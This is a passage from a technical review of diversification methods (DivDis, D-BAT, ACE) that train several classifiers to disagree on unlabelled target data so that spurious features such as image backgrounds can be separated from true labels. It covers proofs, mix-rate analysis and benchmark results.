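If the first model gives "camel" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so the penalty has no effect on how the second model learns to classify that photo. If both models give "camel" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 3.92, and it grows without limit as they become more certain. This is a problem when the unlabelled set also contains camels on sand, because both models should be certain about those and the penalty pushes the second one to get them wrong.

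The weight α has to limit that pressure, and Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They needed smaller values when the unlabelled data resembled the source data, as with Camelyon17. Large networks also needed smaller values, because they can more easily learn to disagree on the unlabelled photos without using a different feature for the source photos. For the three natural datasets, they chose α by accuracy on labelled validation data. Lee and colleagues found that choosing λ₁ and λ₂ for DivDis requires less information, since on Waterbirds and CelebA the settings with high accuracy on held-out source data also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on target data.

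With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one model's predicted class as one label and groups all other classes into a second label, then applies the same formula. To build a larger ensemble, it trains each new model to reduce its average agreement with all earlier models.

### A proof for two features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a very simple setting, their objective makes the second model's prediction equal the feature that the first model ignores (Theorem 3.1). The setting has two binary features and a binary label. In the source data, both features always equal the label, and each label has probability ½. The first model has learned one feature and ignores the other. The unlabelled data contain the two feature combinations missing from the source data, in equal shares.

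With the background as the feature that the first model has learned, the proof amounts to filling in four rows:

| Photo | Where it occurs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Source data | "cow" | "cow", to fit the source label |
| Camel on sand | Source data | "camel" | "camel", to fit the source label |
| Cow on sand | Unlabelled data | "camel" | "cow", to disagree |
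| Camel on grass | Unlabelled data | "cow" | "camel", to disagree |

The first model is certain of its predictions, so one of the two products in the agreement formula disappears, and the average penalty becomes

½ [ −log p₂("cow" | cow on sand) − log p₂("camel" | camel on grass) ]

This is lowest, at zero, when both probabilities are 1. The last column then matches the animal in every row.

The result depends on unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations. If the unlabelled photos showed only cows on sand, training would not determine the prediction for a camel on grass. If they were all like the source photos, the two training goals would contradict each other. The theorem also assumes that the model has only the two features to use. With real photos, models can disagree in many other ways, and Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling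 the unlabelled photos from the source photos is easier than learning another feature. The second model can then invert its answers on every photo that resembles the unlabelled ones, like the head with swapped labels.

The two groups criticise each other's choice of penalty. Lee and colleagues object that two models can disagree on every example while using the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply with a version of the toy problem on the plane, in which they fix one model on the wrong coordinate. The second model that disagreed with it most used the right coordinate, while the one with the least mutual information had a diagonal boundary that mixed the two. However, they drew their unlabelled points only from the two quadrants where the coordinates conflict, and Lee and colleagues' target data covered all four. The right second model should disagree with the first on every unlabelled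 example if the coordinates conflict on all of them, but on only half if they conflict on half. Each objection is therefore correct for the kind of unlabelled data its authors had in mind.

### Together or one after another

DivDis trains all its heads at once, while D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence, the first of them in the ordinary way. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks together but found it unstable. In their two-dimensional example, sequential training produced one very simple boundary and one slightly more complex one, whereas joint training produced two that were both more complex than necessary. They consider losing the simplest solution a drawback because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and the easiest feature may be the right one.

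Sequential training guarantees that the ordinary model is among the candidates, but it needs a full network for every hypothesis. DivDis uses one shared network and adds only a head for each hypothesis. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, going from two heads to four increased the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. However, a head cannot use a feature that the shared network has discarded. DivDis reduces this risk by training the shared network on the disagreement loss along with the heads, which encourages the network to keep information about the animal.

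The order of training makes it harder to tell which part of a method produced a result. Benoit and colleagues therefore built a sequential version of DivDis to compare the two losses under the same conditions. Their proofs about DivDis cover only this version, because heads trained at the same time interact in more complicated ways.

### Different gradients instead of different answers

An earlier method, from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021), needs no unlabelled target data. It trains a set of models in parallel and penalises them for having similar input gradients on the source examples, such as cows on grass. An input gradient lists how much a model's score would change with a small change in each input value. If the input consists of one number for the animal and one for the background, an animal classifier has the gradient (1, 0) and a background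 classifier has (0, 1). The penalty is the dot product of the two gradients, which is 0 for this pair and 1 for two background classifiers.

A photo has thousands of input values, so one model could recognise grass on the left side of the picture and another could recognise it on the right. Their gradients would have a dot product of zero, but both would call a cow on sand a camel. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that this is why the method did poorly in their test, where two models had to learn two features and no pair learned both well. They add that more models might have helped, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96. In the follow-up *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) also keep the gradients close to directions in which real data vary, so that the models rely on meaningful features.

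Lee and colleagues compared gradient penalties with DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each from a different collection: handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and CIFAR photos. In the source data, any of the four pictures predicts the label. For each picture, they tested all the models on collages where only that picture determined the label, and reported the best accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the upper limit in the table is an oracle's accuracy.

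| Method | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 separate models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models with a shared network | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
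| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Four DivDis heads did about as well as 8 or 16 separate models with a gradient penalty, except on the CIFAR photos, which they hardly learned. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, 16 models with a gradient penalty learned only the digits, while the DivDis results changed little. DivDis had one advantage in this comparison, because it was also trained on unlabelled collages in which the four pictures were no longer correlated, and the gradient-penalty models were not.

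The choice between the two approaches is still open. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares several ways to keep hypotheses different while they adapt to incoming target data. A gradient-based strategy had the highest average accuracy on a set of shifts that included Waterbirds and coloured digits, but average accuracy can hide failures in the smallest groups.

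### The first results

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on benchmarks from which they had removed all conflicting source examples. They trained two heads, with the original validation set as unlabelled target data, and used 16 target labels to choose the better head. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset (label and spurious feature) | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird and background) | 7.0% | 82.4% |
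| CelebA-CC (open mouth and lipstick) | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC (attractive and smiling) | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair and high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC (heavy make-up and big lips) | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (logical relation and negation) | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The 16 labels alone cannot explain the result on Waterbirds-CC, because the ordinary ensemble reached only 36.0% even when target labels were used to choose between its two networks. Two models trained with a gradient penalty, in Lee and colleagues' own implementation, scored 33.4%. DivDis did worse than ordinary training on one task, wavy hair, where the ordinary network was already fairly accurate in its worst group.

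Accuracy does not show which feature a head uses, so Lee and colleagues also inspected the two heads they had trained on MNIST-CIFAR with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction. On source images where both heads predicted the same label, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed a drain. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737, and for patients with one it stayed at about 0.90. Part of the gain may come from having more images, since a standard method that trains the network on its own predictions for the same unlabelled X-rays reached 0.721 for patients without a drain.

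Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models per dataset and kept the one that did better on validation data. The results below are average accuracies from experiments in which the unlabelled data had the same distribution as the test data. The researchers also tried other unlabelled data.

| Dataset | Correlation in the source data | Ordinary model | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST (digit shape and colour) | Complete | 12.3% | 90.2% |
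| MNIST with clothing | Complete | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Complete | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Incomplete | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | Not planted | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Not planted | 80.3% | 93.1% |

Colored-MNIST has ten digits, each with its own colour in the source data, so 12.3% is close to guessing. The three largest gains are on datasets with a planted, complete correlation, but even there the second model did not always learn the intended feature well. It reached 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR, whereas a different network that Shah and colleagues trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%. The gain on Office-Home is within the variation between runs. Camelyon17 is the clearest success without a planted feature, although we cannot tell from the rise in accuracy what the ordinary model had relied on. Averaging the two D-BAT models gave 91.9% there, slightly less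 than the better model alone.

These first results for both methods came from the people who designed them, and the unlabelled data suited the purpose well. Benoit and colleagues later tested both methods using the published code and found that the choice of network could matter as much as the training objective. On Waterbirds, the best DivDis hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% with a pretrained network and 28.9% with an untrained one. For D-BAT, the figures were 59.1% and 25.3%. Among pretrained networks, using the second best instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and the best network for Waterbirds-CC was not the best for Office-Home.

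Training more hypotheses did not make up for this. When Benoit and colleagues went from two hypotheses to five on Waterbirds-CC, using each method's second-best network, DivDis's accuracy stayed between 48% and 52% and D-BAT's stayed at 57.1%. Changing only the mix rate of the unlabelled set lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and the mix rate that suited one method did not suit the other.

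## On how many examples should the models disagree?

People who use DivDis or D-BAT collect unlabelled target photos without knowing what proportion show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. This proportion matters because the goal is to get one classifier for the animal and one for the background, and each method's agreement penalty is lowest for that pair at only one value of the proportion.

Take again the 1,000 target photos with a mix rate of 0.1, of which 50 show a cow on sand and 50 a camel on grass. The right pair of classifiers agrees on the remaining 900, so one classifier's answer is a good guide to the other's. Their mutual information is

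log 2 − H(0.1, 0.9) ≈ 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats

DivDis therefore penalises the right pair. The penalty would fall to zero if the two heads also disagreed about 400 of the other photos, but one head or the other would be wrong about each of those 400. D-BAT penalises the right pair on 90% of the photos, the ones that both classifiers get right. If every model is 99% certain of every answer, the average D-BAT penalty is 3.53 for the right pair and 0.02 for two models that disagree about every photo.

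The same calculation for other mix rates, with labels still balanced, gives:

| Mix rate | Mutual information of the right pair (nats) | Photos on which the right pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0% |

DivDis does not penalize the right pair of classifiers when the mix rate is 0.5, and D-BAT does not penalize it when the mix rate is 1. At a mix rate of 1, the two classifiers always give opposite answers, so their mutual information, which DivDis minimizes, is as high as that of two identical classifiers.

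Each objective also includes a source loss, which counteracts the penalty because a head that misclassifies cows on grass in the target data will usually misclassify them in the source data too. The result of training therefore depends on the relative strength of the two losses and on which other functions the network can express.

### A boundary that turns with the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues worked out the result for a toy problem like that of Lee and colleagues, with source points in only two opposite quarters of a square. The true label depends on whether a point lies left or right of the centre, and the spurious rule goes by whether it lies above or below. The rules agree in the source quarters and conflict in the other two. Every hypothesis is a straight line through the centre. The first hypothesis is the horizontal line, which they assume ordinary training finds, and the question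 is which line each method finds second. Their Proposition 1 answers it for two mix rates:

| Mix rate of the unlabelled points | Second line with D-BAT | Second line with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical (the true rule) | Diagonal |
| 0.5 | Horizontal, with the labels swapped | Vertical (the true rule) |

The DivDis column can be derived by counting points. To fit the source data, the second line must agree with the first in the two source quarters, so the lines can disagree only on conflicting points. To be statistically independent, they must disagree on half of all unlabelled points. At a mix rate of 1, every unlabelled point is conflicting, so the second line can disagree with the first on only half of them, and it cuts the conflicting quarters down the middle. At a mix rate m between 0.5 and 1, it labels a share 0.5/m of the conflicting points correctly, which is half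 at 1, two thirds at 0.75 and all at 0.5. Over the same range, the line turns from 45° to 56° to 90°. Below 0.5, there are too few conflicting points, and the lines could be independent only if the second one misclassified points in the source quarters.

D-BAT works perfectly when every unlabelled point is conflicting, as in the two-feature proof by Pagliardini and colleagues. If the unlabelled data also include points from the source quarters, the penalty pushes the second model away from the source labels there. The proof treats all predictions as certain, so agreeing on even one such point makes the penalty infinite, and it outweighs the source loss however small the weight α. D-BAT then returns the horizontal line with its labels swapped, which gets every source point wrong.

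In theory this happens at any mix rate below 1. Real classifiers are never completely certain, and when Benoit and colleagues trained linear ones on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's decision boundary rotated gradually as the mix rate fell. A small neural network trained with D-BAT showed the same conflict, misclassifying some of its training points at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, whereas with sequential DivDis it fitted them throughout. In their experiments, the original DivDis, which the proof does not cover, found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the true rule at 1.

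### The same sweep on images

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate on MNIST-CIFAR by changing how often the unlabelled images reversed the source pairings of digits and vehicles. They tested the better of the trained hypotheses on balanced images. As in the proposition, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. A method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy at other mix rates.

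Part of the decline occurs whatever the choice of loss. As the mix rate approaches 0, every method falls to chance, because the digit and the vehicle conflict in almost none of the unlabelled images. Above 0.5, however, conflicting images are plentiful, and DivDis still gets worse as their number grows.

Adjusting α did not fix this. Benoit and colleagues picked the best α for each mix rate using labelled, balanced validation images, which a real user would not have, and each method's best mix rate stayed the same. Training more hypotheses did not help either, and stacked images of digits and clothing gave a similar pattern.

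The effect was much milder on CelebA-CC, here with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The table gives average accuracy:

| Mix rate of the unlabelled portraits | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best where the proposition predicts, but using the other method's best mix rate lowered average accuracy by less than two points, and the two methods performed almost equally at a mix rate of 1. Average accuracy may hide larger losses in the smallest group. Even so, the 30-point drop looks like a worst case from a dataset whose two features are unusually easy to separate.

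Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled data with a mix rate that suits the loss, or combining the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate. Both options require knowing roughly how many target examples are conflicting.

### ACE: disagreement on a limited number of examples

ACE, the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. It trains the heads to disagree on that share of the target examples and leaves them free to agree or disagree on the rest.

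With two heads and two labels there are two patterns of disagreement. Either head 1 predicts "cow" and head 2 "camel", or the reverse. Each training step fits both heads to a batch of labelled source photos as usual and then does the following with a batch of target photos:

1. For each photo and each pattern, multiply the probabilities that the two heads give to the pattern's labels. The product is the photo's score for that pattern.
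2. For each pattern, select the k photos with the highest scores.
3. Train both heads towards the pattern's labels on the selected photos, using ordinary cross-entropy.
4. Add nothing to the loss for the other photos.

Suppose the batch contains four photos, k is 1, and the heads have just begun to differ:

| Photo | Head 1's probability of "cow" | Head 2's probability of "cow" | Score for "cow", "camel" | Score for "camel", "cow" |
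|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cow on sand | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Camel on grass | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

ACE selects the camel on grass for the first pattern and the cow on sand for the second. For the cow on sand, the loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.6 ≈ 1.02, and it falls as head 1 becomes more certain of "camel" and head 2 of "cow". Head 1 is turning into the background classifier and head 2 into the animal classifier. The cow on grass and the camel on sand add nothing to the loss, so ACE does not train either head to misclassify them.

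Each head has its own term in this loss, so ACE pushes both heads towards confident predictions even if their initial predictions are uncertain, which D-BAT's penalty cannot do.

The lower bound determines k. With 1,000 target examples and a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 examples, or 50 per pattern. In practice it selects them batch by batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target images, so a bound of 0.1 meant about three images per pattern in each batch.

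ACE is a form of self-training, in which a network's own predictions serve as labels. Self-training can reinforce early mistakes, and at the start of training the heads are nearly identical, so their scores don't reliably identify conflicting photos. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the bound at zero and raise it by the same amount every epoch (one pass through the training data). This schedule helped a little with a final bound of 0.1, and a great deal with a final bound of 0.5 on target sets with a low mix rate, where 0.5 is far too high. One possible reason is that they kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, which may often have come from an epoch before the bound had risen too far.

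### Why a lower bound can be enough

Daniels and colleagues justify ACE with the concept of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule measures how well a prediction fits the truth, and it is proper if no prediction gets a better score than the truth itself. The truth here is the right pair of classifiers, so a disagreement loss is proper if no other pair has a lower loss. For two heads and two labels, they prove that

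- D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1;
- DivDis's mutual information loss is proper only at the mix rate r* = q₁(0) q₂(1) + q₁(1) q₂(0), where q₁(0) is the share of target examples that the first correct classifier labels 0, and the other terms follow the same notation;
- ACE's loss is proper whenever the bound for each pattern is no higher than the true share of examples with that pattern.

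r* is 0.5 when the labels are balanced, as in the cow example, but it can be quite different when they aren't. The CelebA-CC target sets contain many more dark-haired people than blond ones, and for these sets r* equals the actual mix rate when 75% of the portraits are conflicting. A DivDis user therefore can't simply aim for a half-and-half mixture.

In the proof for ACE, the right pair of classifiers gives every conflicting photo a score of 1 for its own pattern and every other photo a score of 0. If the target set contains at least k photos of each pattern, the k highest scores for each pattern all belong to photos that have it, and the loss is zero. If it contains fewer than k, the selection also includes photos on which the right pair agrees, and those add to the loss. In the set of 1,000 photos with a mix rate of 0.1, a bound of 0.1 selects exactly the 50 cows on sand and the 50 camels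 on grass. A bound of 0.5 selects 250 photos per pattern, 200 of which do not have that pattern.

A proper loss doesn't penalise the right answer, but it may be equally low for many wrong ones. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training without any disagreement loss is proper too. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's disagreement loss is zero for any two heads that confidently disagree about the required 100 photos, even if they are the wrong 100. A bound that is too low therefore doesn't penalise the right answer, but does little to rule out wrong ones. If half the photos are conflicting, a bound of 0.1 gives the heads no training signal on 400 of those 500.

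The proof also applies to the target set as a whole, so it doesn't account for variation between batches. In random batches of 64 from a balanced set with a mix rate of 0.1, each pattern appears in 3.2 photos on average, but more than a third of batches contain fewer than three photos of a given pattern. A bound of 0.1 is too high for those batches. Setting the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate would leave room for this variation.

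A bigger problem arises when the two conflicting patterns are not equally common. When half of the CelebA-CC target portraits are conflicting, dark-haired women make up 49% of the set and blond men 1%. Splitting a bound of 0.1 evenly requires 5% of each, which violates the condition for blond men even though 0.1 is well below the overall mix rate. For datasets with such imbalances, Daniels and colleagues applied one bound to both patterns together. The choice had a large effect on the results, with separate bounds working better on balanced datasets and a combined bound on unbalanced ones. The user therefore needs some idea of how the conflicting examples are divided as well as how many there are.

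None of these proofs automatically extends to tasks with more than two labels. For such tasks, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that losses from earlier work on maximising disagreement can fail to do so, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model.

### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, against DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with a complete source correlation. The artificial datasets were a version of the toy problem on the plane, digits stacked with clothing, and MNIST-CIFAR. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of MultiNLI-CC. They used mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They mainly measured how well the two heads together predicted both features, compared with ordinary training and averaged over the datasets and three random seeds.

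ACE did better than the earlier methods where its bound was valid and fairly close to the true mix rate. The bound of 0.1 is therefore better suited to target sets with few conflicting examples, and the bound of 0.5 to those where at least half conflict. DivDis and D-BAT did worse as the mix rate moved away from the values at which their losses are proper, in line with Benoit and colleagues' results. In worst-group accuracy on the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method at all mix rates, including those for which the bound was too high and the theory does not guarantee good results.

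ACE loses its advantage when the bound is a poor match for the data. With a bound of 0.1 on a target set where every example is conflicting, it uses only a tenth of the available signal, whereas D-BAT's loss is exactly right for such a set. On the original Waterbirds, where the source correlation is incomplete, ACE with a bound of 0.1 had lower worst-group accuracy than DivDis.

Daniels and colleagues' tuning may have favoured ACE. They chose the weight of each disagreement loss by the total validation loss on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. This criterion suits ACE, whose disagreement loss is an ordinary classification loss on the selected examples, better than D-BAT, which can achieve a low total by disagreeing on everything. For D-BAT, they chose the stopping point by source loss instead. They also tuned the weights on target sets with a mix rate close to 0.5 and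 reused them for the other sets, although they expected D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the methods, but Benoit and colleagues' attempt to tune α separately for each mix rate suggests that the gap would have remained.

These results also come from ACE's own designers. Aligned AI, which Armstrong co-founded, paid for part of the work, and Fortune (2023) reported that a patent on ACE was pending.

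### Can the mix rate be inferred?

A user who doesn't know the mix rate could try several bounds and see where training begins to fail. Daniels and colleagues propose this because ACE's loss is an average over the selected examples, so its values for different bounds are comparable. If 10% of the target photos are conflicting, two heads, one that has learned the animal and one the background, can reach a low loss at any bound up to 0.1. At a bound of 0.2, those heads agree on half the selected photos, and the loss rises. The user can take the highest bound before the rise as an estimate of the mix rate, without needing target labels.

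They tested the idea on their four image datasets. For each, they trained ACE with many combinations of two settings, the overall bound and the bound for the rarer pattern, and drew a smoothed map of the validation loss. The loss indicated the mix rate very strongly on the two stacked-image datasets and moderately strongly on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

Choosing a bound from such a map requires a cutoff for how much the loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues take the highest bound whose loss is within a cutoff of 20%, and they acknowledge that they picked this cutoff knowing the true mix rates and the test results. They describe it once as the 20th percentile of the estimated losses and once as 20% of their range, which are different rules and can select different bounds. They did not test the cutoff on a dataset they hadn't used to choose it. The experiment therefore shows that validation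 loss contains information about the mix rate, but not that a user without labels could extract it. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because every point on the map is a separate training run.

Even with a better cutoff, the estimate may not match the mix rate. A low loss at some bound means that the heads can disagree confidently on that share of new target photos. They could do so using any feature that varies among the target photos and doesn't worsen the source predictions, such as the type of camera. The estimate is then the share of photos on which two learnable rules differ, which equals the mix rate only if one rule uses the animal and the other uses the background.

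Daniels and colleagues suggest replacing the search with a method that detects unfamiliar examples, or with the model's uncertainty, so that the bound could adjust during training. They warn that such a detector would have to ignore photos that are unfamiliar but not conflicting. A night photo of a cow on grass looks unlike the source photos, but both classifiers should still call it a cow.

Two methods from 2026 avoid estimating the mix rate. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3, so the share of examples meant for disagreement is known in advance, but blurring creates no conflicting examples. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* does not use disagreement. It trains one model to do as well as possible on the worst of a set of plausible target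 distributions. The method is meant for cases where strong spurious correlations coincide with very little unlabelled target data, and it raised target accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. Because it produces a single model, it cannot use disagreement to flag the cow on sand.

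## When does disagreement separate the wrong features?

Even when the mix rate suits the loss, a diversification method can produce two hypotheses that disagree on the right number of photos and are both wrong. A large network can fit the source photos and still give any labels to other photos. There are q^N ways to label N target photos with q classes, or 2^1000 for 1,000 photos and two classes. If the network can express them all, they all belong to the near-optimal set, but only one is correct. An agreement penalty excludes pairs of labellings that agree too often, but it leaves an enormous number of other pairs.

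Benoit and colleagues turned this counting argument into a proof. Their Proposition 2 shows that for N target examples with two possible labels, whatever the true labelling, there are 2N − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half the examples and none is more than 50% accurate. With 1,024 target photos, a user could therefore have 2,047 diverse hypotheses, none of them more than 50% accurate.

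The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. With four columns, the rows are

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

Reversing every sign gives four more rows. Let plus stand for "cow" and minus for "camel", and apply the eight rows to one target photo of each kind:

| Labelling | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Accuracy |
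|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + − − (the truth) | cow | cow | camel | camel | 100% |
| + − + − | cow | camel | cow | camel | 50% |
| + + + + | cow | cow | cow | cow | 50% |
| + − − + | cow | camel | camel | cow | 50% |
| − − − − | camel | camel | camel | camel | 50% |
| − + − + | camel | cow | camel | cow | 50% |
| − + + − | camel | cow | cow | camel | 50% |
| − − + + (animal, swapped) | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0% |

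Any two of the seven wrong labellings differ on at least two of the four photos. DivDis could learn the background labelling and + − − +. These two are statistically independent and each predicts "cow" half the time, so the mutual information and the label penalty are both zero, as they are for the background and animal classifiers. D-BAT could pair the background labelling with its swapped version, which disagrees with it on every photo.

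The construction works for any true labelling, because reversing the labels of the same photos in all eight rows doesn't change how far apart the rows are. It needs a Hadamard matrix of size N, which exists whenever N is a power of two but not for every N. The proposition doesn't state this restriction. With three photos, for example, the formula gives five wrong labellings, but at most three can meet the conditions. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for q classes, where q is a prime number and N is a power of q. In that version, there can be qN − 1 hypotheses, each at most 1/q accurate, with any two agreeing on at most 1/q of the examples.

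### What the network contributes

The proposition shows that diverse and useless hypotheses exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A network would need a strange rule to label photos in the pattern + − − +. Benoit and colleagues checked whether D-BAT and DivDis produce such rules. To compute a hypothesis's agreement score, they trained two new networks on its labels and measured how often the two agreed on further images. A high score means that the labels follow a pattern that such networks learn easily.

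On a two-class CIFAR task with a planted spurious labelling, the true labels scored 0.83, and a hypothesis with random labels outside the source data scored 0.63. D-BAT's and DivDis's hypotheses scored 0.82 and 0.81, so both methods had found orderly rules, but these hypotheses were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. On Waterbirds, the hypotheses also scored at least as high as the true labels, with or without pretraining. Pretraining still greatly improved worst-group accuracy, as described earlier, so its benefit must come from changing which orderly rule the network finds.

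Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows five of them, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
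|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% / 67.7% / 70.5% | 58.3% / 58.2% / 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% / 36.1% / 49.4% | 25.2% / 27.1% / 28.3% |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1% / 57.2% / 22.7% | 75.9% / 79.2% / 70.7% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9% / 55.5% / 38.9% | 61.2% / 61.9% / 47.9% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 9.2% / 47.6% / 11.2% | 55.5% / 61.6% / 10.3% |

The table shows the source of the earlier gaps of roughly 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best networks. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than diversification: the best network with ordinary training beat every other network with either method. On Waterbirds-CC, no model with ordinary training exceeded 35.6%, so diversification was necessary for a good result, but its effect on these five networks ranged from a gain of 44 points to a loss of 10.

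ImageNet accuracy would not have helped a user choose a network. The transformer pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the pretrained networks but was never the best in these tests. The one pretrained with DINO ranked third on ImageNet, and DivDis failed with it on both datasets.

Training up to five hypotheses with D-BAT did not help because the later models were worse. On Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth models each had a worst-group accuracy of about 45%, well below that of the second. DivDis can train many more hypotheses because each needs only a new head, but its best head got worse as the number of heads grew towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimise, and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

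### One unlabelled set, two networks

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR classes into two groups of five and used the groups as labels. For each of two networks, a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, they chose as a shortcut another way of dividing the images that the network learns more readily than the true labels. The source data contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which both shortcuts matched the true label.

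They built two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In each set, one network's shortcut was wrong on every image, and the other network's shortcut was right on half of them. They then trained D-BAT and tested it on new images chosen in the same way as the unlabelled ones:

| Network | Fully connected network's shortcut always wrong | ResNet-18's shortcut always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.2% | 55.4% |
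| ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever shortcut its network favours, so the same unlabelled images have a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other, and only the first rate suits D-BAT. To collect suitable images, a user has to know which spurious feature the network will learn and how often that feature fails.

The reversal was smaller when a vision transformer replaced the fully connected network. On one unlabelled set, the transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet scored 58.1%. On the other, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet scored 79.0%. When Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from one set to the other, accuracy also changed gradually.

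They designed the data with full knowledge of what each network would learn, much as an attacker would, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. They tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to behave similarly but found it hard to design an equivalent test because its heads train together.

### Recognising the unlabelled data

A second model can also avoid the agreement penalty by recognising the unlabelled photos and reversing the background classifier's answers on them. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce this shortcut.

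They also tested D-BAT with unlabelled data that differed from the test data, though not specifically to look for this shortcut. For Colored-MNIST, they kept the digits 0–4 for training and testing and used randomly coloured digits 5–9 as unlabelled data. For the stacked images, they replaced the clothing or vehicles in the unlabelled data with other categories, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks in MNIST-CIFAR. For Camelyon17, the unlabelled tissue came from a hospital other than the test hospital. For Office-Home, they used unlabelled artworks and tested on real-world photos.

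| Dataset | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data | Ordinary model in the second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 90.2% | 90.1% | 27.1% |
| MNIST with clothing | 94.8% | 89.0% | 52.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 73.3% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 93.1% | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Office-Home | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

Without unlabelled data from the deployment distribution, D-BAT kept most of its advantage over ordinary training on three datasets but lost about two thirds of it on MNIST-CIFAR. On Office-Home, D-BAT had no advantage to begin with.

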